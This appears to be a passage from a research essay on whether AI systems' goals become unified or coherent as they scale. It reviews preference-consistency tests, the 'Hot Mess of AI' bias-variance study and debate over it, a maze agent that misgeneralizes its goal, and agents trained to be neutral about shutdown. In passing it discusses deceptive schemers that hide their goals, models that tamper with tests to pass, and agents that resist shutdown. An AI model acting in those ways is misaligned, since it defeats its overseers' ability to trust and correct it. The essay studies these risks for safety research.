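| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 0.920 → 0.763 | 0.644 → 0.322 |

Reflexivity here means treating two identical portfolios alike, so a model that picks the first 90% of the time scores 0.2. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means keeping the same odds of choosing one portfolio over another when the experimenter adds a third that is clearly worse than both. In both families, the larger model was more coherent on transitivity and less coherent on the other two axioms.

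Part of that decline may arise because the scores depend on the absolute size of a bias, so they tend to fall as all of a model's preferences become stronger. In the raw numbers behind the models' choices, the effect of being listed first was 0.59 for the larger Llama and 0.17 for the smaller one. But the larger model also responded about four times as strongly to a portfolio's expected return. Relative to the strength of its preferences, its position bias was therefore somewhat smaller, which reverses the trend again.

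Researchers can also reach different conclusions from the same answers by changing what counts as a pass. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, five models each judged 12 sets of moral dilemmas, giving 60 sets of choices. Of these, 60% pass if a simple majority of answers on each pair has to fit one ranking, 13% pass if at least 90% of the answers on each pair have to fit it, and 22% pass if the choices only have to fit some mixture of rankings. DeepSeek passed the majority standard in nine of its 12 sets and the 90% standard in none. When the researchers averaged each model's answers across all 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the majority and mixture standards. For three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets.

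### What this does to extrapolation

Anyone who extends one of these trends to more capable systems has to justify the choice of measure. Transitivity in the portfolio test is already at or near its maximum for most models, so it can hardly rise further. If the independence scores kept falling, they would suggest that very large models will be less coherent than present ones. Neither forecast is about goal unification unless the forecaster can show that the measure tracks the merging of values.

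The ladder results should lower confidence in gradual pressure slightly. Under the probabilities supposed earlier, a rise in preference coherence moved someone from even odds to about 55% confidence in gradual pressure over the view that values never merge. Suppose the lack of a clear trend with size in the ladder test is 30% likely if pressure is growing and 40% likely if values never merge, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.75. If the two findings are independent, confidence drops to about 47%, slightly below the original 50%.

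### Reasoning and reflection

In one version of the threshold claim, reflection drives unification. Reasoning raised the strict score in five of the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with and without it, by as much as 32.9 percentage points, so thinking before choosing might be a weak form of such reflection.

Some of the gain could come from flat curves, since the percentage of significantly rising curves fell in all six models. But flat curves can't explain all of Nano's gain. With reasoning, 58.2% of its curves passed and 76.8% rose significantly, so at least 35% did both. Without reasoning, only 25.3% passed, so at most 25.3% did both. The same calculation is inconclusive for Mini and Standard.

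Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) provide independent evidence that models trained to reason choose more consistently. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, they gave 20 models choices between gambles. The order of the options and their framing as gains or losses strongly affected conversational models but had little effect on reasoning models. By comparing related open models, Ge and colleagues traced the difference mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. They used only three basic pairs of gambles, though, so the result may not extend to choices that calculation can't settle.

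Asking a model to write out its reasoning may not be enough to make its choices consistent. When Buchanan and Foster had four models explain themselves before choosing a portfolio, position bias increased in all four, and one switched from favouring the first option to favouring the second. By contrast, *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that among six Qwen 3 models, larger size and longer reasoning were each associated with more consistent answers to reworded questions. But those questions had correct answers, so the improvement may reflect greater competence rather than more coherent values.

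If reflection resolves conflicts between values, it should help most where the conflicts are worst. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4 Standard's strict score from 56% to 90% on ladders about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. Ajayi and colleagues infer that reasoning brings out an order that a model already has rather than creating one. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, since the test included four ladders about life and species and only one about religion.

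In the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning removed about 44% of the failed curves for both Nano and Mini, but only 29% for Standard, the largest of the three. These results don't suggest that larger models gain more from reasoning, as one might expect if they reason better. Three models are too few to establish a trend, however.

The reasoning in these experiments also differs from the reflection that the threshold claim describes. A model answers each question without seeing its other answers, so it can't notice when they form a cycle. Its weights also stay the same, so nothing it concludes carries over to the next question. To test whether reflection unifies values, researchers would have to show a model its conflicting choices, let it decide how to resolve them, and make the decision last, for example by training the model on it. They could then check whether the model also follows that decision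 in choices it had not considered.

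## Measuring whether AI errors become more consistent with scale

An AI that pursued one wrong goal would tend to fail in the same direction, while an AI without a stable goal would fail differently on each attempt. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess theory", that agents become more erratic as they become more intelligent, and tested it with a small survey. In 2026 he and several colleagues measured the errors of AI models directly, which started an argument about whether one can extrapolate from such measurements to superintelligent AI.

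### A survey about intelligence and coherence

Four volunteers listed machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human organisations, 60 entities in all. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the raters his hypothesis. He described coherence in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains what the entity does, how well its behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far it avoids undermining itself.

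The more intelligent one group ranked an entity, the less coherent the other group tended to rank it. This held separately for living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models. The raters judged the machine-learning models far less coherent than living creatures of about the same intelligence.

The first of the three descriptions is close to goal unification, so the survey was directly about the property in dispute. But it recorded opinions, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence, although they mostly agreed about intelligence. They all knew Sohl-Dickstein, who called the survey a pilot. He also suggested that people may mistake behaviour they don't understand for incoherence. A crow might look less coherent than a sea anemone only because we can explain less of what it does.

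One commenter pointed out that the choice of entities could also have created part of the pattern. Suppose an organisation becomes well known if it is either very intelligent or very coherent. Well-known organisations that lack one quality will then usually have the other, even if the two are unrelated among organisations in general.

A less coherent agent can still be more dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 90% of it has an effective capability of 9, while one with a capability of 100 that applies 30% has an effective capability of 30. Another commenter observed that people kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain, even though amoebas are more coherent than people.

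Sohl-Dickstein allowed that the trend might reverse at some level of intelligence, because sufficiently intelligent entities might examine their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent. This is a version of the threshold claim, and he named a precursor, writing that people should worry if intelligence and coherence began to rise together. One reader of the survey, who expected coherence to appear only well above the intelligence of an average person, gave no such sign and disliked having to admit that no experiment possible now would test this belief.

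### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the raters' opinions with a calculation. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and Sohl-Dickstein was one of the team. They gave an AI model the same question many times and divided its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely the answers scatter around their own average. A clock that is always five minutes fast has bias but no variance, while a clock that is equally likely to be five minutes fast or five minutes slow has variance but no bias. The two parts add up to the average squared error:

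error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

The score for a set of questions is the sum of their variances divided by their total error. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 means its mistakes cancel out on average.

Suppose three AI models each write a program many times, and ten automatic tests check each attempt. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so the target is 1 on every test.

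| Model | Behaviour | Accuracy | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always passes five tests, always fails the other five | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| B | Passes each test 90% of the time | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| C | Always passes nine tests, always fails the tenth | 90% | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |

Model B's average on each test is 0.9, which is 0.1 below the target, so its squared bias is 0.01. Its result is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Model B is much more accurate than model A and also much more incoherent. It is exactly as accurate as model C, so accuracy alone does not determine the score.

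Accuracy and error-incoherence are nevertheless linked. If a model passes a single test with probability p, its error on that test is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p). Dividing one by the other gives:

error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

On any one test that a model sometimes fails, its error-incoherence therefore equals its pass rate. If a model improves from never passing a test to passing it half the time, that improvement alone raises its error-incoherence on the test from 0% to 50%. Across a whole set of tests, error-incoherence falls when the model stops failing the tests it used to pass only some of the time, leaving mostly failures that it repeats every time.

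Hägele and colleagues used this calculation for programming tasks. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a related formula that compares probabilities, and found that other versions gave similar results.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks came from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, from MMLU, and from SWE-Bench, in which a model repairs real software and automatic tests check the result. They also asked safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. On one of these, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt.

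When the researchers grouped questions by how long a model reasoned about them, its errors were more inconsistent in the groups with longer reasoning. This was the clearest finding, and it also held for programming tasks that took more actions. The pattern may be a little less general than the abstract suggests, because the researchers' graphs omit some sets of safety questions that showed no noticeable trend.

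Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this result. Hägele and colleagues therefore also split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but error-incoherence was substantially higher when the model had reasoned for longer.

The effect of model size was less uniform. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest group, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although this trend was noisy. Gemma 3, another family of open models, showed a similar split, while Llama 3's error-incoherence did not rise with size on the hardest questions. Larger models were more accurate in all three families.

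The link between pass rates and error-incoherence could produce this split between hard and easy questions without any change in the models' goals. On a hard question, a larger model may go from repeating one wrong answer to sometimes finding the right one, which raises its error-incoherence. On easy questions, it may stop making occasional errors and keep only a few consistent ones, which lowers its error-incoherence.

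Hägele and colleagues also made errors more consistent by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaging them in groups. Averaging n answers divides the variance by n and leaves the bias unchanged. For a model with a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, averaging nine answers cuts the variance to 0.01 and the error-incoherence from 90% to 50%. Averaging doesn't change the model itself, so whatever values it has stay the same. The researchers point out that an AI acting in the world usually can't average its attempts, because it can't undo the first one.

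### Small networks that imitate an optimiser

With language models, nobody knows for certain what goals a model has, if any. Hägele and colleagues therefore built a case in which they knew the goal exactly. They wrote a simple optimiser, a procedure that searches for the lowest value of a function, and trained small transformers to imitate it. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. The function was:

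f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

Here x is a list of four numbers, b is where the function is lowest, and the matrix A sets how sharply the function curves in each direction. The condition number of A is the ratio of the sharpest curvature to the gentlest, and the researchers set it to 50. A two-dimensional example is ½(50x² + y²), which has the shape of a long, narrow valley. At (1, 1), the slope across the valley is 50 times as steep as the slope along it, so an optimiser that always goes straight downhill will head for the valley floor first and make little progress along the valley towards the lowest point.

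The hand-written optimiser did this in steps of fixed length. The researchers recorded 20,000 runs of 4,096 steps and wrote the numbers as strings of digits. The transformers, which ranged from about 47,000 to about 5 million parameters, learned to predict each step from the current position, the way a language model learns to predict text. In the test, each transformer started from 4,096 different points and followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps.

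A transformer's error was mostly bias if its end points lay close together but far from the lowest point, and mostly variance if they were scattered around that point. Larger transformers had less of both, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did, so error-incoherence rose. Hägele and colleagues conclude that larger models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

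Part of this result may come from the set-up. An optimiser that takes fixed-length steps can't settle at the lowest point and keeps stepping back and forth across it, so even a perfect imitation of it would end with some scatter and almost no bias. The transformers also always chose the most likely next digit, so their variance came from the different starting points, whereas in the tests of language models it came from repeated attempts at the same question.

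The experiment clearly shows that error-incoherence and goal unification are different properties. Every transformer had one training objective, and the larger ones got closer to it while scoring as more incoherent. A rise in error-incoherence is therefore not evidence that a system has several goals or that its goals conflict.

### Objections to the word “incoherence”

The first version of the paper called the measure "incoherence", and a blog post presented the results to a wider audience. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that readers would take the word in its ordinary sense, and that the conclusions about AI safety depended on this confusion. A commenter compared this to an old mistake in AI research, in which someone names a new technical quantity after a familiar human trait, measures it, and then claims to have discovered something about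 the trait.

RobertM's main example was a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of this model's error is variance, so its error-incoherence is above 99.99%, but it almost always does what it aims to do. RobertM asked why a high incoherence score should reassure anyone that the model would not pursue goals contrary to human interests. By the same measure, a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent.

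Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model but thought the nearly perfect one would be much better to have. He expected that when it pursued something it had not been trained to pursue, different copies would pursue different things, and no single copy would pursue the same thing for long. He made an exception for a model whose developers had trained it towards a harmful goal.

His answer is reasonable if the target in the calculation is what people want. In that case the model nearly always does what they want, and its rare failures don't follow a plan. But the score alone can't show that the model does what people want. A model that pursued a harmful goal almost perfectly could also score above 99.99% if an experimenter measured its errors against that goal. Error-incoherence describes departures from a target, so judging a model's goals also requires looking at the target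 and the size of the error.

A skilled agent may also vary its behaviour on purpose. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can't outguess a player who chooses at random with equal odds for each option. If an experimenter treated one option as correct, this player's choices would have high variance, even though they serve the single goal of not losing.

A member of Hägele's team agreed that the word had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The team member also mentioned two other kinds of coherence that matter for safety but that the team had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt resemble one another.

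The team then revised the paper and the blog post. The paper now mostly uses the term “error-incoherence” and discusses what the results do not show. The original post said that scale does not imply “supercoherence”. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues claim only that scale does not imply more coherent errors, and they describe the relationship between a model's intelligence and its error-incoherence as inconsistent. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the original post, which he said they had written much more hastily than the paper. RobertM also made corrections after a commenter objected to his summary of the paper's results.

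RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein still disagree about what the experiments on size show. RobertM thinks that coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most of them, and that several of the apparent exceptions are noise. Sohl-Dickstein replies that error-incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three settings, the survey and the imitation of an optimiser, and that only the language models gave a mixed result. This count gives too much weight to the survey, which did not measure errors. The mixed result also comes from models trained for general use, so it is the most relevant of the three to the values of such models.

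### Difficulty and lack of ability

The comparison within each question did not persuade everyone that long reasoning makes errors less consistent. One reader suggested that a long argument can make any answer to a question look plausible, while a short one may be able to do so for only one or two. Longer attempts would then spread over more answers because of the nature of the question, regardless of the model.

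Another result in the paper supports this doubt. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, which limit how much thinking a model may do, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning itself caused inconsistency, a larger budget should have increased error-incoherence. It seems more likely that a model reasons for unusually long when an attempt is going badly or when it wavers between two answers. Hägele and colleagues don't claim to know the mechanism.

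RobertM also objected to treating bias as a sign of a wrong goal. The small transformers had a large bias because they could not follow the optimiser's path, which does not suggest that they had a different goal. Sohl-Dickstein found this distinction between ability and propensity confusing, because a lack of ability can also make a system tend to behave in a particular way.

For the threshold claim, it matters whether a consistent error comes from a misconception or a goal. A student who believes that whales are fish will give the same wrong answer in every biology exam, which is bias, but the student isn't trying to mislead the examiner. Most consistent errors on MMLU and GPQA are probably misconceptions like this. A researcher could tell a misconception from a goal by changing the incentives or offering the missing information. The student would correct the answer after reading a book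 about whales, while someone who wanted to mislead the examiner would not.

RobertM complained that the paper leaves out deceptive schemers, meaning AIs that behave well in order to pursue hidden goals later. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a schemer is a system whose failures are mostly bias, since it consistently brings about an outcome that people did not want. That is correct for a schemer that has begun to act, but one that is still waiting would give the right answers during the test, so there would be no error to divide into bias and variance.

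### Extending the trend to superintelligence

RobertM concluded that the experiment with small transformers provides “approximately no evidence” about superintelligent AI. Sohl-Dickstein answered with an argument from scaling laws. A scaling law relates a model's error to its size by a formula such as:

error(N) = c × N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. According to Sohl-Dickstein, current progress in AI depends on the discovery that such laws often hold from toy systems up to intelligent models. He therefore expects measured relationships between bias and variance to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

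The argument works best if bias and variance each follow their own law, as they roughly did for the small transformers. Suppose that both start at 0.05, and that each tenfold increase in size divides the squared bias by ten and the variance by two:

| Size | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 10× | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.03 | 83% |
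| 100× | 0.0005 | 0.0125 | 0.013 | 96% |

If these trends continue, error-incoherence will approach 100% while total error approaches zero. The prediction about incoherence therefore describes the few mistakes that a very large model will still make.

Sohl-Dickstein is right that people who dismiss every small experiment because it is small would also have dismissed the early scaling laws, which turned out to be very useful. But extrapolating from small models requires a consistent trend, and the language models' results did not follow one. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions and sometimes rose on hard ones. Questions that are hard for present models will be easy for better ones, so an upward trend on a given question may later reverse.

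Sohl-Dickstein expects smarter models doing more complex tasks to make more incoherent errors, because larger models' errors are not consistently more coherent, while errors on longer tasks are consistently less coherent. His forecast depends on whether people give AI harder tasks faster than AI gets better at them. A future model might do today's longest tasks as easily as current models answer a simple question.

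A defender of the threshold claim can also object that none of the models the laws describe could rewrite its own values, which is the supposed cause of unification, so the trend may not continue in a system that can. Trends in other properties of AI have sometimes broken abruptly. But, as with the preference tests, someone who makes this objection can't later cite a smooth rise in coherence as support.

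Another commenter thought the whole exchange missed the original argument. In this commenter's view, coherence and agency are closely tied to the ability to make plans, carry them out and adapt them quickly, regardless of how existing AI systems behave. The necessary abilities might come from larger transformers, software built around them, a later stage of training or a completely different design. The commenter argued that "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have to pursue long and complex goals coherently to achieve anything useful, and that knowing whether it ran on transformers would help predict when it arrived but not what happened afterwards.

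Under this reply, the argument claims only that a system is coherent if it can do certain things, so the measurements don't count against it. Researchers can test that claim once systems can do those things. The reply also doesn't show that a system's goals are unified, because people with many separate values can complete long projects, as the Apollo engineers did. Such projects require people to keep their plans consistent and correct their mistakes, but don't require anyone's values to merge.

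The commenter still saw a use for the research, because many people in AI safety had assumed that transformers would become more coherent as they grew, and nobody had properly justified this. An experiment on existing models can test that assumption, even if it can't test the more general argument.

### What the results could count against

One reader explained how error-incoherence might bear on the well-known worry that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its intended goals do. In an unfamiliar situation, such an AI would competently pursue the wrong goal, so it would usually fail in a consistent way. For example, a video-game program that was meant to collect a coin learned to run to the right, and it kept doing so competently when the coin was elsewhere. If AI instead learns the right goal before it becomes reliable, its failures should be mostly variance.

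The small transformers behaved in the second way, since their bias fell first, and this counts slightly against the worry. But the researchers trained them on examples of correct steps towards a single objective, so they had hardly any wrong objective to learn. The reader who proposed the connection considered the paper extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI.

Hägele and colleagues also leave room for a consistent pursuit of the wrong goal. They divide bias into two parts:

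bias = bias from the training objective + bias in the training objective

The first part is how far the model's average behaviour departs from what its training rewarded. The second is how far the training objective departs from what the developers intended. For example, a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to tamper with them. Greater capability should reduce the first part and the variance, but it doesn't correct a badly chosen objective. Hägele and colleagues believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it would dominate where objectives are poor. Their results therefore give no reason to expect random failures from a capable model trained towards the wrong objective.

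Error-incoherence has a more basic limitation as a measure of goal unification. It compares repeated answers to the same question, while unification concerns what an agent does in different situations. Grace's agent, which pays more for a red ball on Tuesdays, will give the same answer every time someone asks it on a Tuesday. Because those answers don't vary, its error-incoherence is zero however many separate values it has. The small transformers had high error-incoherence even though they had only one objective.

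The mixed relationship between size and error consistency should barely change anyone's confidence in gradual pressure towards unification. Suppose this result is 45% likely if such pressure is growing and 50% likely if values never merge. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9, which lowers someone's confidence from 50% to about 47%. A finding that errors became steadily more consistent with size would have raised confidence by only slightly more, because fixed misconceptions could also have caused it.

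Researchers could get closer to the question by keeping the direction of each bias, which squaring removes. Suppose two models divide 100 hours of computing time between projects in four unrelated settings, and experts have agreed on the right division in each. The first model always gives ten hours too many to the project that would increase the model's own access to computers. The second gives that project ten hours too many in two settings and ten too few in the other two. Both models repeat their choices exactly, so each has a squared bias of 100 in every setting and an error-incoherence of zero. But a single goal could explain all four of the first model's errors more simply than it could explain the second's.

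If pressure towards unification is growing, a single goal should predict a larger share of such errors in more capable models, including in settings that their developers never trained them on. This is hard to test because bias can't be defined without an agreed right answer, which is why Hägele and colleagues chose exams and automatic tests. The choices that would reveal most about an agent's values are often ones people disagree about.

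## Small trained agents with several goals or incomplete preferences

Researchers can more easily check whether separate goals merge in a small agent than in a language model, because they know exactly what the agent's training rewarded, can run it thousands of times, and can examine its internal computations. One group studied a maze-solving network that had learned more than one goal. Another trained agents to have no preference between some of their options, to test whether they could still become competent.

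### A mouse that goes for the cheese or the corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a neural network that steers a mouse through mazes. Turner, who co-created shard theory, proposed and supervised the project. The network has 3.5 million parameters and comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a study of agents that competently pursue goals their developers did not intend. It trained for 200 million steps in 100,000 mazes. Whenever the mouse reached the cheese, the network received a reward and the run ended. In these mazes, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block in the top right corner, so heading for the corner usually brought the mouse close to it.

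Mini and colleagues then tested the network in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. In some mazes the mouse went to the cheese, and in others it ignored the cheese and went to the top right. The mazes have no loops, so the routes to the cheese and the corner are the same until they split at a single square. In 5,239 runs with such a fork, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to take the cheese when the cheese was close to the corner, a few steps from the fork, or close to the fork in a straight line.

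The researchers conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. But an agent with one fixed scale of value would also choose differently at different distances. Suppose cheese is always worth 10, the corner is always worth 6, and each step subtracts 1. If the corner is two steps away, its net value is 4. The agent would choose cheese three steps away, which has a net value of 7, over the corner, but it would choose the corner over cheese nine steps away, which has a net value of 1.

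The effect of straight-line distance is more informative. A planner with fixed values would measure distance in steps, because the mouse can't walk through walls. This network was more likely to go to cheese that looked close in the picture of the maze, even when the number of steps was the same, as one would expect if seeing cheese activates a shard. The evidence is modest, though, since leaving out straight-line distance lowers the statistical model's accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. Mini and colleagues also analysed 13 networks whose training had placed the cheese in corner blocks from 3 to 15 squares wide, and the effect had the expected direction in nine of them.

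### Editing the network

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers called activations. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels in which high activations marked the cheese's position. To test whether these channels affected the mouse's route, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly the cheese's position, along with some other information.

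The researchers could also redirect the mouse by raising one activation out of 32,768. The mouse then often went to the matching place in the maze as if the cheese were there, though this worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

Next, they recorded how the activations differed with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this difference while the network was running made the mouse largely ignore the cheese. Adding a similar difference for the corner drew the mouse further into the corner. Doing both at once produced both effects. But adding the cheese difference did not make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner difference did not make it avoid the corner.

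These edits show that part of the network processes the cheese separately, but not that the cheese is a separate goal. Even an agent with a single goal has to represent where things are. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese difference usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which would also change the route of an agent with a single goal. The best evidence for situation-dependent goals is still the mouse's behaviour at the forks. It shows at least that a network can be trained on a single reward without acquiring the single goal of getting that reward.

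### Longer training and more goals

Longer training or more varied mazes might not have merged the two goals. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that agents kept heading for the corner even when the cheese was spread over a larger block, which made the corner an imperfect guide to its location. Extra mazes also can't correct an agent if both goals call for the same route, because such mazes give no training signal in favour of the intended goal (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, 2025).

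Training can remove a mixture of goals when the reward clearly favours one of them. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained agents to act as a mouse finding cheese on an open grid. The cheese was sometimes in the top left corner and sometimes in a random place. In a typical run where the placement was random 60% of the time, the mouse first moved up or left at random, then learned to go to the corner but pick up the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Each behaviour lasted a long time, then quickly gave way to the next. When the cheese was always in the corner, the agent learned to seek only the corner.

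Elliott and colleagues explain the delay with a theory of an idealised learner, which favours whichever policy has the lowest value of:

n × regret + complexity × log n

Here n is the number of runs the learner has seen, regret is the average reward that the policy misses, and complexity measures how precisely the network's parameters must be set to produce the policy. Complexity averaged about 126 for the mixed policy and about 329 for the cheese-seeking policy. If the mixed policy misses 0.1 more reward per run than the cheese-seeking policy, the learner switches to the cheese-seeking policy when n / log n reaches (329 − 126) / 0.1 = 2,030, after about 20,000 runs. If it misses only 0.01 more, the switch comes after about 250,000 runs, and if it misses no more, the learner never switches. Nobody has worked out exactly how this learner corresponds to real training, but the example shows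 why a mixture of goals that misses little reward can persist for a very long time.

In the experiment by Elliott and colleagues, the reward favoured cheese, so training replaced a policy that pursued both the corner and the cheese with one that pursued only the cheese. This change was also not the merger that the threshold claim predicts, in which an agent combines the values it already has.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number of goals. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve agents learned to find one object, such as a red cross, and the others went on to learn a second. Brown and Young then had each agent choose between the objects in all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some colours and shapes that no agent had seen in training.

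The goals the agents learned in the first stage still influenced them after the second, even when the second object shared no features with the first. Agents whose training had covered more features also pursued more kinds of object. Yet each agent's choices fitted a single ranking fairly well. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, and in about 90% of the held-out pairs these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

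These agents show that preference coherence can appear without pressure against inconsistency, since nothing in the training rewarded consistent choices between unfamiliar objects. It is harder to tell whether their goals are unified. One list of scores covers all the mazes, but the mazes differ only in their layout and objects, so an agent had little opportunity to value a red cross differently in different circumstances. Brown and Young also used only one network design, with 4.8 million parameters, and trained it once for each sequence of goals. No published experiment appears to vary the size of such agents and measure whether their separate goals merge.

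### Agents that choose at random between short and long runs

An agent can also lack a single goal because it has no preference between some of its options. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained agents to have such gaps for safety, since an agent with no preference about when people shut it down has no reason to resist. They wanted agents to have preferences between runs of the same length but not between runs of different lengths. They define preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X, and lacks a preference if it picks between them at random.

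The agents moved around small grids collecting coins. In the main example a run lasts four moves, unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The best coin it can reach in a short run is worth 2, and in a long run 3. An agent with an ordinary reward learns to press the button and take the larger coin. To prevent this, Thornley and colleagues had each agent repeat the same grid 64 times, and made the reward for a coin depend on its earlier choices:

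reward = λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the current run, N is how many times the agent has already chosen a run of this length, and k is the number of lengths available. c is the value of the coin, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length, and λ is 0.9. Suppose an agent is on its fifth run, after three long runs and one short one. For another long run, the exponent is 3 − 4/2 = 1, so the agent gets 0.9 times the normal reward. For a short run, the exponent is 1 − 4/2 = −1, so the agent gets about 1.11 times the normal reward.

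The agent can't alternate between lengths because it can't tell which run it is on. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy that earns the most reward under this scheme chooses the length at random and then collects as much as it can in the time available.

They measured the two halves of this behaviour separately. Usefulness is the fraction of the available coins that an agent collects, given the length it has chosen. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length, where P(l) is the probability of choosing length l:

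neutrality = −Σ P(l) × log₂ P(l)

With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each one equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Agents with the special reward reached a neutrality of 0.995 (a split of roughly 54 to 46) and a usefulness of 0.900. Agents with an ordinary reward had a neutrality of 0.199 (about 97 to 3) and a usefulness of 0.936.

An agent might also choose at random because it values two options equally. Improving one option slightly can distinguish this from having no preference, as with the violin and the trip to see a sister. Thornley and colleagues came close to this test when they varied one coin's value from a hundredth to a hundred times the other's. Between a tenth and ten times, neutrality stayed above 0.5, so the agents still chose each length at least 11% of the time. But the researchers trained new agents for each value, so the experiment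 shows that training can produce random choice between unequal options. It does not show whether an agent without a preference will still lack one when an option improves.

### Networks and language models

These first agents were tables listing the probability of each move in each position, so they could not apply what they had learned to a new grid. A follow-up, *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, used neural networks and tested them on grids they had not seen. It also fine-tuned four language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. Each prompt described a task, such as analysing a data set, and the model had to choose when it would be shut down and how well it would do the work. The table gives the neural networks' results on new grids, for two training algorithms, and the language models' results on new kinds of task.

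| System | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, special reward | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, special reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid agents (PPO) | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Grid agents (A2C) | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.031 | 0.798 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.020 | 0.759 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.058 | 0.648 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
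| gpt-oss-20b | 0.036 | 0.880 | 0.999 | 0.993 |

The language models provide better evidence of incomplete preferences than the tables did. The same model chose both lengths on many prompts, even though the long run usually offered a higher score and the size of the gap varied. In an earlier version of these experiments, some of the apparent randomness came from the order of the options. When the researchers reran them with the order randomised, most of the randomness remained, even among answers to questions with the same order.

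Competence can therefore grow while preferences stay incomplete, at least in this range of capability. The grid agents trained with the special reward did better on new grids than those trained with the ordinary reward, perhaps because random choices kept them from memorising the training grids. Among the language models, neutrality was highest in the model with the most parameters and lowest in the one with the fewest, whereas one would expect the opposite if capability made preferences more complete. But four models from different developers are too few to show a trend.

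The usefulness measure also misses a disadvantage of incomplete preferences. In the main example of the 2024 experiments, an agent that takes short and long runs equally often collects coins worth 2.5 on average, while one that always takes the long run collects 3. Both can have a usefulness of 1, because the measure compares each run only with others of the same length. A developer who selected agents by the total value of their coins would choose the second agent, whose preference is complete. The special reward in these experiments kept the agents' preferences incomplete, so the results don't show whether incomplete preferences would survive ordinary selection.

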